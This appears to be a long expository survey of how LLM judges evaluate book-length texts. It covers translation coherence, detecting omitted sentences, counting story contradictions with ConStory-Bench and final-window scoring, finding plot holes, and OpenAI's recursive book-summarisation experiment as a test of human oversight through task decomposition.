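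Human annotations of this kind may also not record coherence. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, made incoherent Korean documents by taking each segment from a different translation system. Ten professional translators marked errors in these and in normal documents, then scored each segment from 0 to 100. The normal documents averaged a score of 86.1 and 2.31 errors per segment, and the mixed ones averaged 86.9 and 2.37. The translators also didn't mark more errors near the joins between segments, where the style was most likely to change.

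Readers could see the difference when asked about it. In a separate test with 102 pairs of passages, they were asked which passage read like the work of a single translator, and they picked the normal one 87.3% of the time. Annotators probably didn't mark the problem because the annotation form had no place to record it. Each segment was acceptable on its own, so there was no obvious word to highlight.

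Kim and colleagues also tried 14 automatic metrics, and none scored the mixed documents meaningfully lower. One of them, GEMBA-MQM V2, shows the full source text but only one segment of the translation at a time, so it could not compare one translated segment with the next. Focus Sentence Prompting, which shows the full translation, was not among the 14.

The experiment covers one language pair, uses a simpler annotation scheme than MQM, and tests only the incoherence caused by mixing systems. It still weakens the case for treating human error lists as a definitive evaluation of a long translation. Researchers who want to know whether a translated novel is coherent need to ask human readers directly.

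### Sentences that are missing altogether

A more obvious gap in Focus Sentence Prompting is that its prompts cover only the sentences in the translation, so none covers a sentence the translator skipped. The judge can catch a missing phrase within a sentence, but a translator could leave out a whole paragraph without a penalty. Domhan and Zhu acknowledge this and recommend fine-tuning where possible.

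Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, used Focus Sentence Prompting as their main judge of literary translations and added separate checks for omissions. They calculated the score from the error density, with weights of 1, 3 and 5 for minor, major and critical errors:

score = 100 − (weighted errors / length in tokens) × 1,000

A 2,000-token translation with four minor errors, two major errors and one critical error has a weighted total of 15 and a score of 92.5. The score cannot fall below zero. Dividing by length makes long and short texts comparable, but it does not address omissions.

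Tan and colleagues planned to inspect any translation whose length was less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 times that of the source. None fell outside this range, which rules out the loss of half a chapter. But one missing sentence in a 2,000-word passage changes the ratio by less than 1%, too little for this check to detect. They also compared each document's wording with a human translation, which is another rough way to detect a single missing line.

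### Matching the sentences of a whole book

*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEGALE ("segment, align and evaluate"), a method that checks directly for missing sentences. It extends existing metrics such as COMET and MetricX, which are small models trained to predict human scores. COMET can take only 512 tokens per text, and a preliminary test showed that MetricX scores change little when sentences are missing, even when the text fits within the model's input limit.

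A program first splits the translation into sentences. A second program converts each sentence of the source and the translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the closest overall match between the two texts from beginning to end. It can match one long sentence with two short ones or leave a sentence unmatched. An unmatched source sentence suggests an omission, and an unmatched sentence in the translation suggests an addition.

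The program applies a penalty for each sentence it leaves unmatched, and this penalty has to be set carefully. If it is too high, the program will pair unrelated sentences rather than leave them unmatched, and if it is too low, the program will discard good matches. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps. When the share of unmatched sentences suddenly jumps, or the penalties on the matched pairs become suspiciously low, it goes back one step and keeps that result.

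The metric then scores each matched pair, and unmatched sentences get the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. Suppose 90 pairs score 0.85 on COMET and 10 source sentences have no match. The average drops from 0.85 to 0.765:

(90 × 0.85 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 0.765

SEGALE also reports the share of unmatched sentences separately, so a user can tell a clumsy but complete translation from a fluent one that leaves out content.

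Wang, Ding and colleagues tested the method on the same WMT data that Domhan and Zhu used. Besides the original texts, they made three altered versions. In the first, they removed 10% of the source sentences, so that the translation appeared to contain additions. In the second, they removed 10% of the translated sentences, and in the third they merged 10% of neighbouring source sentences. They compared SEGALE with the correct alignment and with mwerSegmenter, an older program that matches texts by their wording and needs a human translation to do so. The table gives the Kendall correlation between COMET scores and human judgments:

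| Version | Correct alignment | SEGALE | mwerSegmenter | Unmatched: actual / SEGALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0% / 0.7% |
| Additions | 0.385 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 10% / 11.2% |
| Omissions | 0.352 | 0.349 | 0.218 | 10% / 5.8% |
| Merged sentences | 0.310 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0% / 1.2% |

SEGALE comes close to the correct alignment, and its advantage over mwerSegmenter is largest for omissions. For additions, the two perform almost equally with COMET, but SEGALE does better with MetricX. Even a perfect alignment gives a correlation of only about 0.31 on the original texts, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the metric and the human scores. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.31 means that the metric orders roughly 66% of the pairs correctly.

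The omission test is easier than it looks because SEGALE and the reference scores both give every missing sentence the worst score. No annotator had judged the altered translations, so Wang, Ding and colleagues assigned a penalty of 25 for each missing sentence in place of a human score. A real reader might not miss "He nodded" but would certainly miss the sentence that names the murderer. SEGALE also left only 5.8% of sentences unmatched when the true figure was 10%. Where a source sentence's translation had been removed, it probably often matched the sentence with a neighbour's translation instead.

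These test documents were also far shorter than books. To demonstrate their method on a book, Wang, Ding and colleagues had seven open models translate a Chinese novel into English in pieces of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Most models got sharply worse at 4,000 or 8,000, largely because of omissions and additions. At 4,000 tokens, EuroLLM-9B summarised the text instead of translating it. Only Qwen2.5-72B stayed fairly stable. The demonstration used one book and no human ratings, so it shows that the method can run on a novel but not how accurate it is there.

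Researchers have since adopted SEGALE for live speech translation, where systems often skip or add material. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses it because mwerSegmenter often cut sentences in half. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) also uses it.

SEGALE assumes that the translation follows the order of the source, so a moved paragraph may look like an omitted one. The metrics in these tests also scored each matched pair without the surrounding text. For a translated novel, it would make sense to use SEGALE to list the source sentences with no match, have a person check the list, and then use Focus Sentence Prompting on each chapter. None of these studies tested this combination, and it would still miss a character's name changing from one chapter to another.

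## Counting contradictions across a long story

Suppose that in chapter 4 of a novel a surgeon amputates a lighthouse keeper's left hand, and in chapter 38 the keeper grips a railing with both hands. A judge who scores the chapters separately will accept both, because each is consistent on its own. A judge who reads the whole novel must remember the surgery 34 chapters later to notice the contradiction.

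Contradictions are good candidates for counting because they are easier to verify than most faults in fiction. Readers can disagree about whether a plot drags, but anyone can compare the two sentences about the keeper and see that they conflict.

### How ConStory-Bench works

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a test of how often language models contradict themselves when writing fiction. It has 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A judge model then looks for 19 subtypes of error in five categories:

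| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterisation | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography |
| Facts and details | Appearance, names, quantities |
| Narrative and style | Perspective, tone, style |

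The judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, goes through each story with a separate prompt for each category:

1. It extracts passages that could conflict with others, such as statements about a character's age.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict.
4. It puts the results into a standard report.

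In one story, a box of donated books is dated 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother giving the books away in the late 1970s. The report quotes both passages, so an editor can check a contradiction like this in seconds without rereading the story.

This procedure doesn't handle abandoned plot elements well, because a mystery that the author forgets has no second passage to quote. It also can't distinguish errors from deliberate contradictions, such as when a character lies about her age or the ending overturns what the reader believed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

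### Testing the checker with planted errors

To find out how much the checker misses, Li and colleagues had a model produce 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each category. The checker found 550 of them. It also flagged 72 passages that didn't match a planted error, so 88% of its flags were correct. It was best at factual details, where it found 62.5% of the errors, and worst at narrative and style, where it found 35%.

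Two professional web novelists did far worse on the same stories, finding 17% of the errors according to the paper's text and 14% according to its table. They earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. Reading 200 stories of the benchmark's length once, at 240 words a minute, would take at least 111 hours, so the novelists either had much shorter stories or skimmed. Their scores therefore don't show that people are bad at spotting contradictions.

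The checker's own result also calls for caution, because a model planted the errors, and contradictions that a model writes on purpose may be more obvious than accidental ones. But some of the 72 supposed false alarms could be real mistakes that nobody planted.

### Where contradictions appear

Li and colleagues recorded where the original fact and the contradiction appeared for seven subtypes of error. For six of them, the fact appeared on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction at 34% to 49%. Geographical contradictions had the widest average gap, 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a story of 9,000. Perspective errors, such as a switch from "he" to "I", had an average gap of only 4.7%. A judge can therefore catch most perspective errors within a single chapter, but needs several chapters to catch geographical contradictions.

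These positions are surprisingly early. If both passages fell at random, the first would average 33% and the second 67%. Models may contradict themselves mostly in the first half, where they introduce many facts at once, or the checker may read the beginning more carefully than the end. The test with planted errors could have distinguished these explanations, but its results show the checker's success by category, not by position.

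### Errors per 10,000 words

Longer stories have more room for errors, so ConStory-Bench uses error density. If E is the number of errors and W the number of words:

error density = E / (W / 10,000)

Error density is the number of errors per 10,000 words, so an 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.5. A model's overall density is the mean over all its stories, so a short story counts as much as a long one. Li and colleagues give an example with five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, which contain 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 errors. The mean of the five densities is 1.43, but in the example they divide the total errors by the total words, which gives 1.83.

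A model can also get a low density of contradictions by ending a story early, before it has had much chance to contradict itself. *ConWriter* (2026), which tests a story-writing system, therefore considers density together with story length. Li and colleagues add a ranking based on W / (1 + E), where W is the story's length in words and E is the number of errors. An error-free story of 8,000 words therefore scores ten times as high as an error-free story of 800.

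According to *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), the official error count, E, records only whether each of the 19 subtypes occurs in a story. If a character's eyes change colour six times, that counts as one error. E can therefore never exceed 19. This hardly matters for a short story, but a 100,000-word novel can't have a density above 1.9 errors per 10,000 words, however many contradictions it contains.

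Dividing the number of errors by length is fair only if errors increase in proportion to length. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their stories, but errors might increase faster in a novel, because each new passage has to agree with everything before it. Ten chapters make 45 pairs that could conflict, while 40 chapters make 780, about 17 times as many.

### Judges list too few errors in longer stories

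Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that the measured density falls with length instead. They were developing NstAgent, a program that uses a language model to write novels, and had a judge read complete stories that an early version had written from 20 prompts:

| Story length in words | Subtypes found | Density of subtypes | Contradictions found | Density of contradictions |
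|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.1 | 1.47 | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.50 | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The density of subtypes, the official measure, fell by roughly 40% as story length rose from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. Part of this fall comes from counting each subtype only once, but the density of individual contradictions also fell, by 26% and then 31%. At the rate for the 20,000-word stories, a 100,000-word story would contain about 18 contradictions, but the judge listed only about half that many.

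Wan and Chen conclude that the writing hadn't improved and that the judge couldn't list every contradiction in such a long text. Nobody counted the actual number of contradictions in these stories, so the longer ones could have been more consistent. That seems unlikely, because they contained much more that could be contradicted.

Judges also undercount when researchers know or control the number of errors. Domhan and Zhu's judges flagged fewer translation errors when given the same documents in groups of five. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that most judges reported too many errors when experts had marked fewer than six, and too few when experts had marked more than six. Radiology reports are short, so this undercounting fits Domhan and Zhu's suggestion that models tend to end long lists early.

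*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) found that models' F1 score for detecting errors in financial documents was 58% for stock research reports, which are short, and under 10% for bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. Length may not explain the whole gap, because prospectuses differ from research reports in many other ways.

### Reporting only the last 10,000 words

Wan and Chen solve the problem by keeping the long input but shortening the list the judge has to produce, much as Focus Sentence Prompting does for translations. They insert a marker near the end of the story. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker, wherever the earlier one is. E counts only these contradictions, and W is the number of words after the marker.

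Suppose a 100,000-word story has 40 chapters of about 2,500 words each, and the marker goes before chapter 37, leaving a final window of four chapters, or about 10,000 words. If the lighthouse keeper is missing a hand earlier in the story but grips the railing with it in chapter 38, the judge should report the contradiction. It should also report a conflict between chapters 37 and 39. If the lighthouse has 199 steps in chapter 12 and 84 in chapter 29, the judge should ignore the discrepancy, because both passages come before the marker. If the judge reports seven contradictions in total, the density is 7 per 10,000 words of the final window.

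The window covers about 10,000 words at every story length. That means the last five of 25 chapters in a 50,000-word story, normally the last seven of 15 in a 20,000-word story, and all ten in a 10,000-word story. One writing system produced shorter chapters in the 20,000-word stories, so Wan and Chen used its last eight. Seven would have come to only 9,300 words, compared with 10,500 for the other system, and the smaller window would have raised its density.

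Abandoned plot elements are an exception because the judge looks for them in the entire story. Wan and Chen still divide their number by the length of the window, which exaggerates their share of the errors in long stories. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the writer, their share of NstAgent's errors rises from 15% at 10,000 words to 26% at 100,000. Leaving them out lowers all the error densities but doesn't change which system does better in the longer stories.

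The table shows the density of individual contradictions for two writing systems. RollSum writes each chapter from an outline and a summary of the story so far, and rewrites the summary after every chapter. NstAgent keeps a structured record of characters, past events and unresolved plot threads, and can look things up in earlier chapters.

| Model and writing system | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
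|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RollSum | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, RollSum | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The steep decline with length is gone, and RollSum now gets worse as its stories grow, as one would expect. In one of its 100,000-word stories, a doctor says she was born in 1961, but near the end her birth date is 6 February 1963. The judge flagged 25 contradictions in the last four chapters of that story, compared with 10 in NstAgent's version.

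### Can the judge still find the earlier passage?

The window shortens the list, but the judge still has to remember up to 90,000 words that come before it. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements in stories of all four lengths. The later statement was always inside the window, and the earlier one was just before the window, halfway through the preceding text or in the opening chapter. (In the 10,000-word stories, the window covers everything.)

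The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions and put 119 of them in the right category, even when the two conflicting statements were 101,000 words apart. The result depends heavily on the judge. A weaker one found 93% of contradictions in the shorter stories but only 53% in those of 50,000 and 100,000 words.

The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test doesn't show that the judge would notice a subtle conflict. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) tested seven models on broader questions about novels, including how much time passes in the story, and none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. A model can evidently match two explicit statements across a whole book and still lose track of how much time has passed.

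False alarms are a bigger problem. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, and the judge reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction it was supposed to look for. It classified each real contradiction under an average of about four subtypes. A density of 7 may therefore mean far fewer than seven separate mistakes per 10,000 words. Counting one mistake under four subtypes also inflates the density of subtypes, which Wan and Chen consider the more conservative measure.

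The wording of the prompt also has a large effect on the count. Wan and Chen ran the judge twice on the same 20 stories of 10,000 words, each time telling it to report only errors that came after a marker. One run had no marker. In the other, the marker was placed so that the judge was to check every chapter, and it reported nearly three times as many errors. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage that contained four. When the prompt suggested there were six, it reported six and invented five of them.

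Densities from different studies are therefore not comparable. With o4-mini as the judge, Li and colleagues measured a density of 0.80 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on prompts that asked for a new story. On a selection of the same type of prompt, Wan and Chen measured 6.2 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also counting each subtype once. The newer judge and its prompt probably produce more reports, since the newer model is unlikely to be eight times as inconsistent. *MUSE* (2026) uses the same formula with another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only 38 prompts. Error density is useful for comparing stories within one study, but shouldn't be read as the number of mistakes a reader would find.

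### Are endings typical?

The final window misses any contradiction that occurs entirely within the first 36 chapters. Those chapters form 630 of the 780 possible chapter pairs, so the window covers only 150 pairs, or 19%. An editor correcting the book needs the other 81% checked as well.

When comparing novels, it matters whether endings contain about as many contradictions as the rest of the book, and there are good reasons to expect more. The last four chapters make up 10% of the book, but 19% of all pairs of chapters include at least one of them. If contradictions were spread evenly over all pairs, their density in the last four chapters would be almost twice the average for the book. Endings also contain most of the deliberate reversals, such as the revelation that the dead husband is alive, which the checker can mistake for errors.

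But endings may also contain fewer new names, places and rules that could clash with old ones. Li and colleagues found contradictions mostly in the first half of the story, although their stories were only about a tenth as long. Wan and Chen didn't compare the final window with earlier windows in the same novel, so it's unclear which effect is stronger.

This matters less when two systems write from the same outline, as RollSum and NstAgent did, because their endings cover similar events. It matters more when one novel is a thriller with a twist and the other is a family saga.

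### Plot holes that require reasoning

Many plot holes are less obvious than two conflicting birth dates. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that must be false if everything else in the story is true. Recognising one may require comparing several passages and using some common sense.

To create such errors, they had a model choose a fact from the first act of a story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Human annotators checked the results and accepted about 70%. The final set had 207 flawed stories and 207 unchanged ones, averaging 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averaged 2,703 words.

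The judge had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error, so guessing would be right about half the time:

| Judge | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second check | 74% | 60% |
| OpenAI o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 64% | 56% |
| Undergraduate English students | 76% | – |

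Even the longer stories would take a person only eleven minutes to read, but the best model did barely better than chance on them. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from medium to high reasoning effort, its score on the longer stories fell from 56% to 45%. Length may not explain the whole difference between the two sets, because the set of shorter stories also included myths, legends and historical fiction.

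The models often reported plot holes that weren't there. They mistook a bluffing character for an inconsistent one, or treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. The students rarely made such mistakes but overlooked more details. It therefore makes sense to have a model search for contradictions and a person check the passages it quotes.

A second model can do some of that checking. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to point to the conflicting sentences in the longer stories, a second check raised its score from 0.35 to 0.50, still slightly below the 0.51 that a judge would have scored by always answering "no error". *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) similarly has a judge re-examine each conflict reported in interactive stories and remove those without enough evidence.

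The models that Ahuja and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) has since used the stories to train models. Models are already very good at the simpler task of checking a passage against a supplied list of facts about the story. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on NC-Bench's version, *Codex Violation Detection*. Finding the two passages to compare seems much harder than recognising that they conflict.

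### The cost of checking every pair of chapters

A judge can avoid searching for contradictions by comparing every sentence in a story with every other sentence. Ahuja and colleagues tried this with a small model. It judged 53% of the shorter stories correctly and almost never located the error, because many sentences seem to conflict when read without context. A novel with 6,000 sentences would also require 36 million comparisons, counting each pair in both orders.

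Comparing whole chapters keeps more of the context and requires only 780 comparisons for 40 chapters. The table compares the cost of this method with that of the final window for a 120,000-token novel, at $8 per million input tokens. It assumes one prompt for each of the five error categories and leaves out the cost of the judge's responses.

| Method | Chapter pairs covered | Tokens per category | Cost for five categories |
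|---|---|---|---|
| Final window | 150 | 120,000 | $4.80 |
| Ten windows, one after another | 780 | 660,000 | $26.40 |
| Every pair separately | 780 | 4,680,000 | $187.20 |

The window can also move through the book, which Wan and Chen didn't try. The judge would first read chapters 1 to 4 and report the contradictions in them. It would then read chapters 1 to 8 and report only those that appear in chapters 5 to 8, and so on to the end. The judge would see every pair of chapters together while reading about a seventh as much text as it would if it checked each pair separately. The ten results would also show whether the ending is typical.

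Moving the window also preserves the events between two chapters. Ahuja and colleagues describe a fairy tale in which a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. A judge that sees only the sleep and the chase will report a contradiction. Such mistakes add up over many comparisons. If a judge raised a false alarm for 1% of the pairs in each category, an editor would have 39 false alarms to check.

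Comparing passages in separate pairs still keeps prompts short, and a program can reduce the number of comparisons by first discarding pairs that have little in common. *LegalWiz* (2025) avoids comparing every pair of sentences in legal documents, and in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) a similarity filter discarded only one of 211 conflicting passages. But those documents contained many near-copies of the same text, which are easy to match. Contradictory passages in a novel may have little in common. For example, if the keeper applauds in chapter 38 instead of gripping a railing, the sentence doesn't contain the word "hand".

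## Judging through a tree of summaries: OpenAI's book-summarisation experiment

A judge who can't read a whole book can read a summary of it instead. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of whether people could supervise work on books they hadn't read. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, using feedback from people who had seen only small parts of each book or of its summaries.

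The quality of those summaries is now only of historical interest, because GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and GPT-6.2 Astra accepts 450 times as much. The method is still relevant because human reading speed hasn't increased since 2021. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project as a step towards supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, with book summaries as a convenient example.

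The evaluators, whom Wu and colleagues call labellers, judged summaries of books, not the books themselves. A dull novel can have an excellent summary. A summary that mentions both the lighthouse keeper's amputation and the later two-handed grip on the railing accurately reports the novelist's mistake, while one that omits the railing reads better but hides the mistake. The experiment therefore tested whether a summary represented its book, but not whether someone who read only the summary would judge the book correctly.

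### Building the tree

Researchers now usually call the procedure hierarchical merging. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, where possible at a chapter ending or a blank line.
2. The model summarises each chunk in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises them in at most 192 tokens.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, and the model summarises those in at most 384 tokens. This step repeats until one summary is left.

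Each summarising task is a node in a tree, with the chunks at the bottom and the final summary at the top. For a 100,000-word book, or about 133,000 tokens, the tree looks roughly like this if every summary is as long as the limits allow:

| Level | Nodes | Input to each node | Total length of the summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 222 | 600 tokens of the book | 28,400 tokens |
| Second | 19 | 11 or 12 summaries | 3,650 tokens |
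| Third | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries | 1,150 tokens |
| Top | 1 | 3 summaries | 384 tokens |

That makes 245 nodes. The final summary has at most about 290 words, or one word for every 350 in the book. Shorter texts need fewer levels. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, the tree for *Romeo and Juliet* reduced 25,433 words to 72 section summaries, then to 7 summaries of those, and then to a final summary of 116 words.

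A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, its input includes the summaries of the pages just before them. It does not receive summaries of later chunks.

### Judging one node at a time

Labellers gave feedback either by writing a node's summary themselves (a demonstration) or by reading the node's input and choosing the better of two summaries by the model (a comparison). OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

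Under the instructions, labellers judged summaries on accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important information. Higher in the tree, they also looked for abstraction, meaning that a summary should describe larger developments instead of listing events. They judged each summary relative to its length, so a 100-token summary didn't lose to a 200-token one just because it contained less.

Labellers were to judge a summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. At the top of the tree for the 100,000-word book, they would compare two final summaries by checking them against the three summaries below, which total about 860 words. If one of those three is wrong, a final summary that repeats the mistake is not marked down for it.

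The training also treated each node separately. If a summary of chapter 3 leaves out the drowned sister and this ruins the final summary, that failure doesn't lower the model's reward for the chapter 3 summary. The labeller who judged that summary had little reason to object either, since the sister may have looked like a minor character at the time.

The method therefore assumes that if each summary is good relative to its own input, the final summary will be good relative to the book. But small losses can add up. If each of the four levels preserves 90% of the details that matter, the final summary contains 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of them. At 70% per level, it contains 24%. Real details aren't lost independently like this. A marriage mentioned in dozens of chunks will probably survive, while a clue that appears once is lost if any level omits it.

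### Where the saving comes from

Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. Wu and colleagues estimated that reading and summarising a book took over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books. The 12-hour average also suggests that 240 words a minute is optimistic for careful reading, although the books varied in length.

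A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a chunk and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it, so one item of feedback took about four minutes. Doing this for all 222 chunks of the 100,000-word book would take 14.8 hours, which is longer than the labellers took to read a whole book. The method saves time because labellers check only a few nodes from many books, and the model applies what it has learned to all the others.

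Wu and colleagues trained one version of the model on only the first 10 to 13 chunks of each book and the node directly above them. Surprisingly, it summarised entire books about as well as a version trained on nodes from the whole tree. But this result doesn't help an editor much with a single manuscript, because sampling this way would leave most of its chunks unchecked.

The tree makes it quick to check a single claim. An editor who doubts a sentence in the final summary can find the lower summary it came from and continue down the tree to the passage in the book. In the 100,000-word example, this means reading about 3,500 words, which takes about 15 minutes at 240 words a minute. Tracing doesn't help with omissions, because there is no sentence to trace.

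### Ratings from people who had read the books

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had people read the books. They chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated each other's summaries and those by several versions of the model from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

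Over 15% of the best model's summaries got a 5 and over 5% got a 6, a score OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary's. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

The paper's abstract reports that the model matched human quality on about 5% of books, but in the results section the 5% is a share of summaries. Each version of the model wrote three summaries per book, or 120 in total, so 5% is six summaries, which could come from as few as two books or as many as six. A summary that scored 6 could also be worse than a person's summary of the same book. For the novel *Dear Edward*, one of the model's summaries scored 6.0, and the best human summary scored 6.7.

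At the other end of the scale, a summary of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* got a 2. In the novel, Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors, who include her best friend, Mo. In the summary, Mo dies instead, then appears later at a wedding. The summary also makes Finn's brother another character's brother. Someone judging the novel from this summary might well mark it down for bringing back a dead character, an error the model introduced.

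The method worked better on non-fiction than on fiction. Only six of the 40 books were non-fiction, but their summaries included the two with the highest average ratings, and all six were in the top eleven.

The ratings also count against the assumption that doing each task in the tree well produces a good summary of the whole book. Full-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries for any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the full-book score reflects errors from every level of the tree.

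Giving the model more feedback from the upper levels of the tree didn't solve the problem. The last large model OpenAI trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. OpenAI couldn't explain the decline and didn't rule out a programming error or chance, but did find that labellers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Judges near the top of the tree therefore have less information than those at the bottom, and probably use it less reliably.

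### How mistakes travel up the tree

Some mistakes start at the bottom of the tree because a chunk lacks context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the chunk and summarised the request as a proposal of marriage. A labeller who saw the same chunk might have made the same mistake. Every summary above it would then be written as if the proposal had happened.

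A striking mistake may even be more likely to survive than an accurate but minor detail, because each level keeps whatever looks most important. In the published tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, the final summary has Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave, when in the play he buys it to kill himself there. A plan to murder Juliet would be important enough to include in a short summary, so there was good reason to keep it at the higher levels.

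Chapter summaries can also leave out details that matter to the book as a whole. Wu and colleagues mention early clues in mysteries and small remarks that gradually reveal love or resentment. Each remark may be too minor for a chapter summary, even if the resentment is a main theme of the book. The labellers' most common and serious complaint was that the model confused characters, crediting them with each other's actions. They also found that it missed the essence of many books, focused too much on earlier material and handled flashbacks badly. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

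The model also sometimes filled gaps from memory. When Wu and colleagues gave it a Harry Potter book with many names changed, it translated "you-know-who" as Voldemort, although that character now had a different name. A judge can't tell from a summary whether a detail comes from the book or from the model's training data. This is less likely with an unpublished manuscript, but a sequel or fan fiction could easily cause the same confusion.

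How much information the tree loses depends partly on whether the model knows the reader's question in advance. Wu and colleagues checked whether the final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. The ordinary summaries clearly answered 10. When the model received the question at every node and looked for relevant information, its summaries clearly answered 29. Neither method could have reached 100, because many of the questions seemed to be about a different text.

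An editor could use the same method by building a separate tree for each criterion, such as consistency or pacing. The summary of chapter 3 could then focus on that criterion. But the model would have to process the entire book again for each criterion, and a clue in chapter 3 whose importance only becomes clear later would still look unimportant when the model summarised that chapter.

### Can the work be divided at all?

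Wu and colleagues considered it an open question which tasks people can break into parts this way. They cited an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020) that used film reviews short enough to read in a few minutes. An expert made a claim about a review that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a smaller claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

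With the best settings, this procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and other reasonable ways of combining their estimates gave accuracies of 55% to 59%, not much better than guessing.

Many of the failures resemble the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, which seemed to fit quotations where the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. The review was only about 900 words long, so the same problem will surely occur with a novel.

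Supporters of dividing tasks accept that training a model on whole books would produce better summaries if people could provide the feedback. They argue that feedback on a node takes about the same effort whether the book has 100,000 words or a million, so the method still works when nobody can judge the complete task. They also see the fixed tree as a crude first version. If an unfamiliar character appears in chapter 2, a better system would let the model query a copy that was given chapter 1 to identify the character.

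Critics point to ordinary workplaces, where people have always had strong incentives to divide intellectual work and often do it badly. A lawyer who knows contracts and a business owner who knows what the company needs will usually write a worse contract together than one person who knows both. Engineers on a complex project have to keep explaining their parts to each other, because the best solution to a problem in one part may be to change another. The critics argue that splitting the work among more people, each with less time, only makes these problems worse.

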